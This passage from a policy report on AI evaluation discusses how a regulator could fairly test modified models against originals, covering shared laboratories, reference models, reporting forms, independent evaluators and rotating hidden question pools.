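A modifier and a regulator could avoid many of these differences by sending both models to one laboratory. The US standards agency NIST launched a similar programme in July 2026, which tests models on hidden data in a single environment with common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that process images and text, and with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it cannot yet measure changes across the full range of tasks a general-purpose model can do.

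When several laboratories do the testing, each can also run a reference model, an unchanged third model whose weights everyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B in effect served this purpose in the pilot, because Singapore's low GSM8K score for it revealed the fault in the procedure. A reference model is less useful for correcting scores, because a laboratory's prompts that add five points to the reference model's score may add two or eight to another model's.

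Common reporting rules are cheaper, and ARC Prize's labelled results show how they prevent false comparisons. For a modification, a standard form would need to record at least:

- the exact versions of both models and of the benchmark;
- the harness, prompts, tools and limits on tokens and time;
- the sampling settings and number of attempts;
- the marking method, including the treatment of refusals and cheating;
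- the tasks the tester excluded, and why.

In the pilot, the institutes also discussed registering an experiment's design in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. This would make it harder for a modifier to choose its method after seeing the scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun publishing guidance based on its experience. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the EU and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of agreed practices and open questions. In July 2026 the network followed this with a longer guide to running, tracking and debugging evaluations, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Such guidance can make methods more alike, but it neither requires modifiers to use them nor sets a threshold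 for a significant change.

Independent evaluators address the modifier's incentives more directly. In September 2026, more than 100 signatories to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR's test of Sol shows why editorial control matters, because OpenAI had to approve the published account and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

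The Forum's conditions concern the largest AI companies. A small modifier would struggle to host several evaluation teams. If it chooses its own evaluator, it can choose a lenient one, even if the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result. The Commission could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators from an approved list.

### Fixing the tests

Much of the disagreement would disappear if the Commission prescribed the questions, the harness, the prompts and the marking. The GSM8K result supports this, since the scores converged once the three institutes aligned their methods. A company would also know in advance what to measure, which is one of the main attractions of the compute criterion.

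But testers agree most easily on tests that no longer show much difference between models. The institutes acknowledged that GSM8K was probably saturated when they used it, so testers could agree on its scores and all miss the same improvement.

Prescribed tests would also go out of date quickly. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, when a regulation naming it would probably still have been in consultation. If the questions were published, a modifier could train its model on them or avoid the skills they measure. Vanschoren warns that skilled adversaries can get round fixed benchmarks.

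A better compromise is to keep the procedure fixed but change the questions regularly. The Commission could keep a private pool of questions, draw a new set for each period and test both the original and the modified model on it. The comparison would remain fair even if the new set were harder than the last, because it would be the same for both models. The pool would have to stay hidden from every company concerned, which is difficult when developers help to pay for benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

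Renewing the questions makes it harder to treat companies equally over time, because a gain of five points on this year's questions may represent more progress than five points on last year's. The Commission could estimate how much the difficulty had changed by running the same reference models on both sets, as long as those models did not solve or fail nearly every question. It would also have to replace the reference models every few years, with some overlap between the old and the new.
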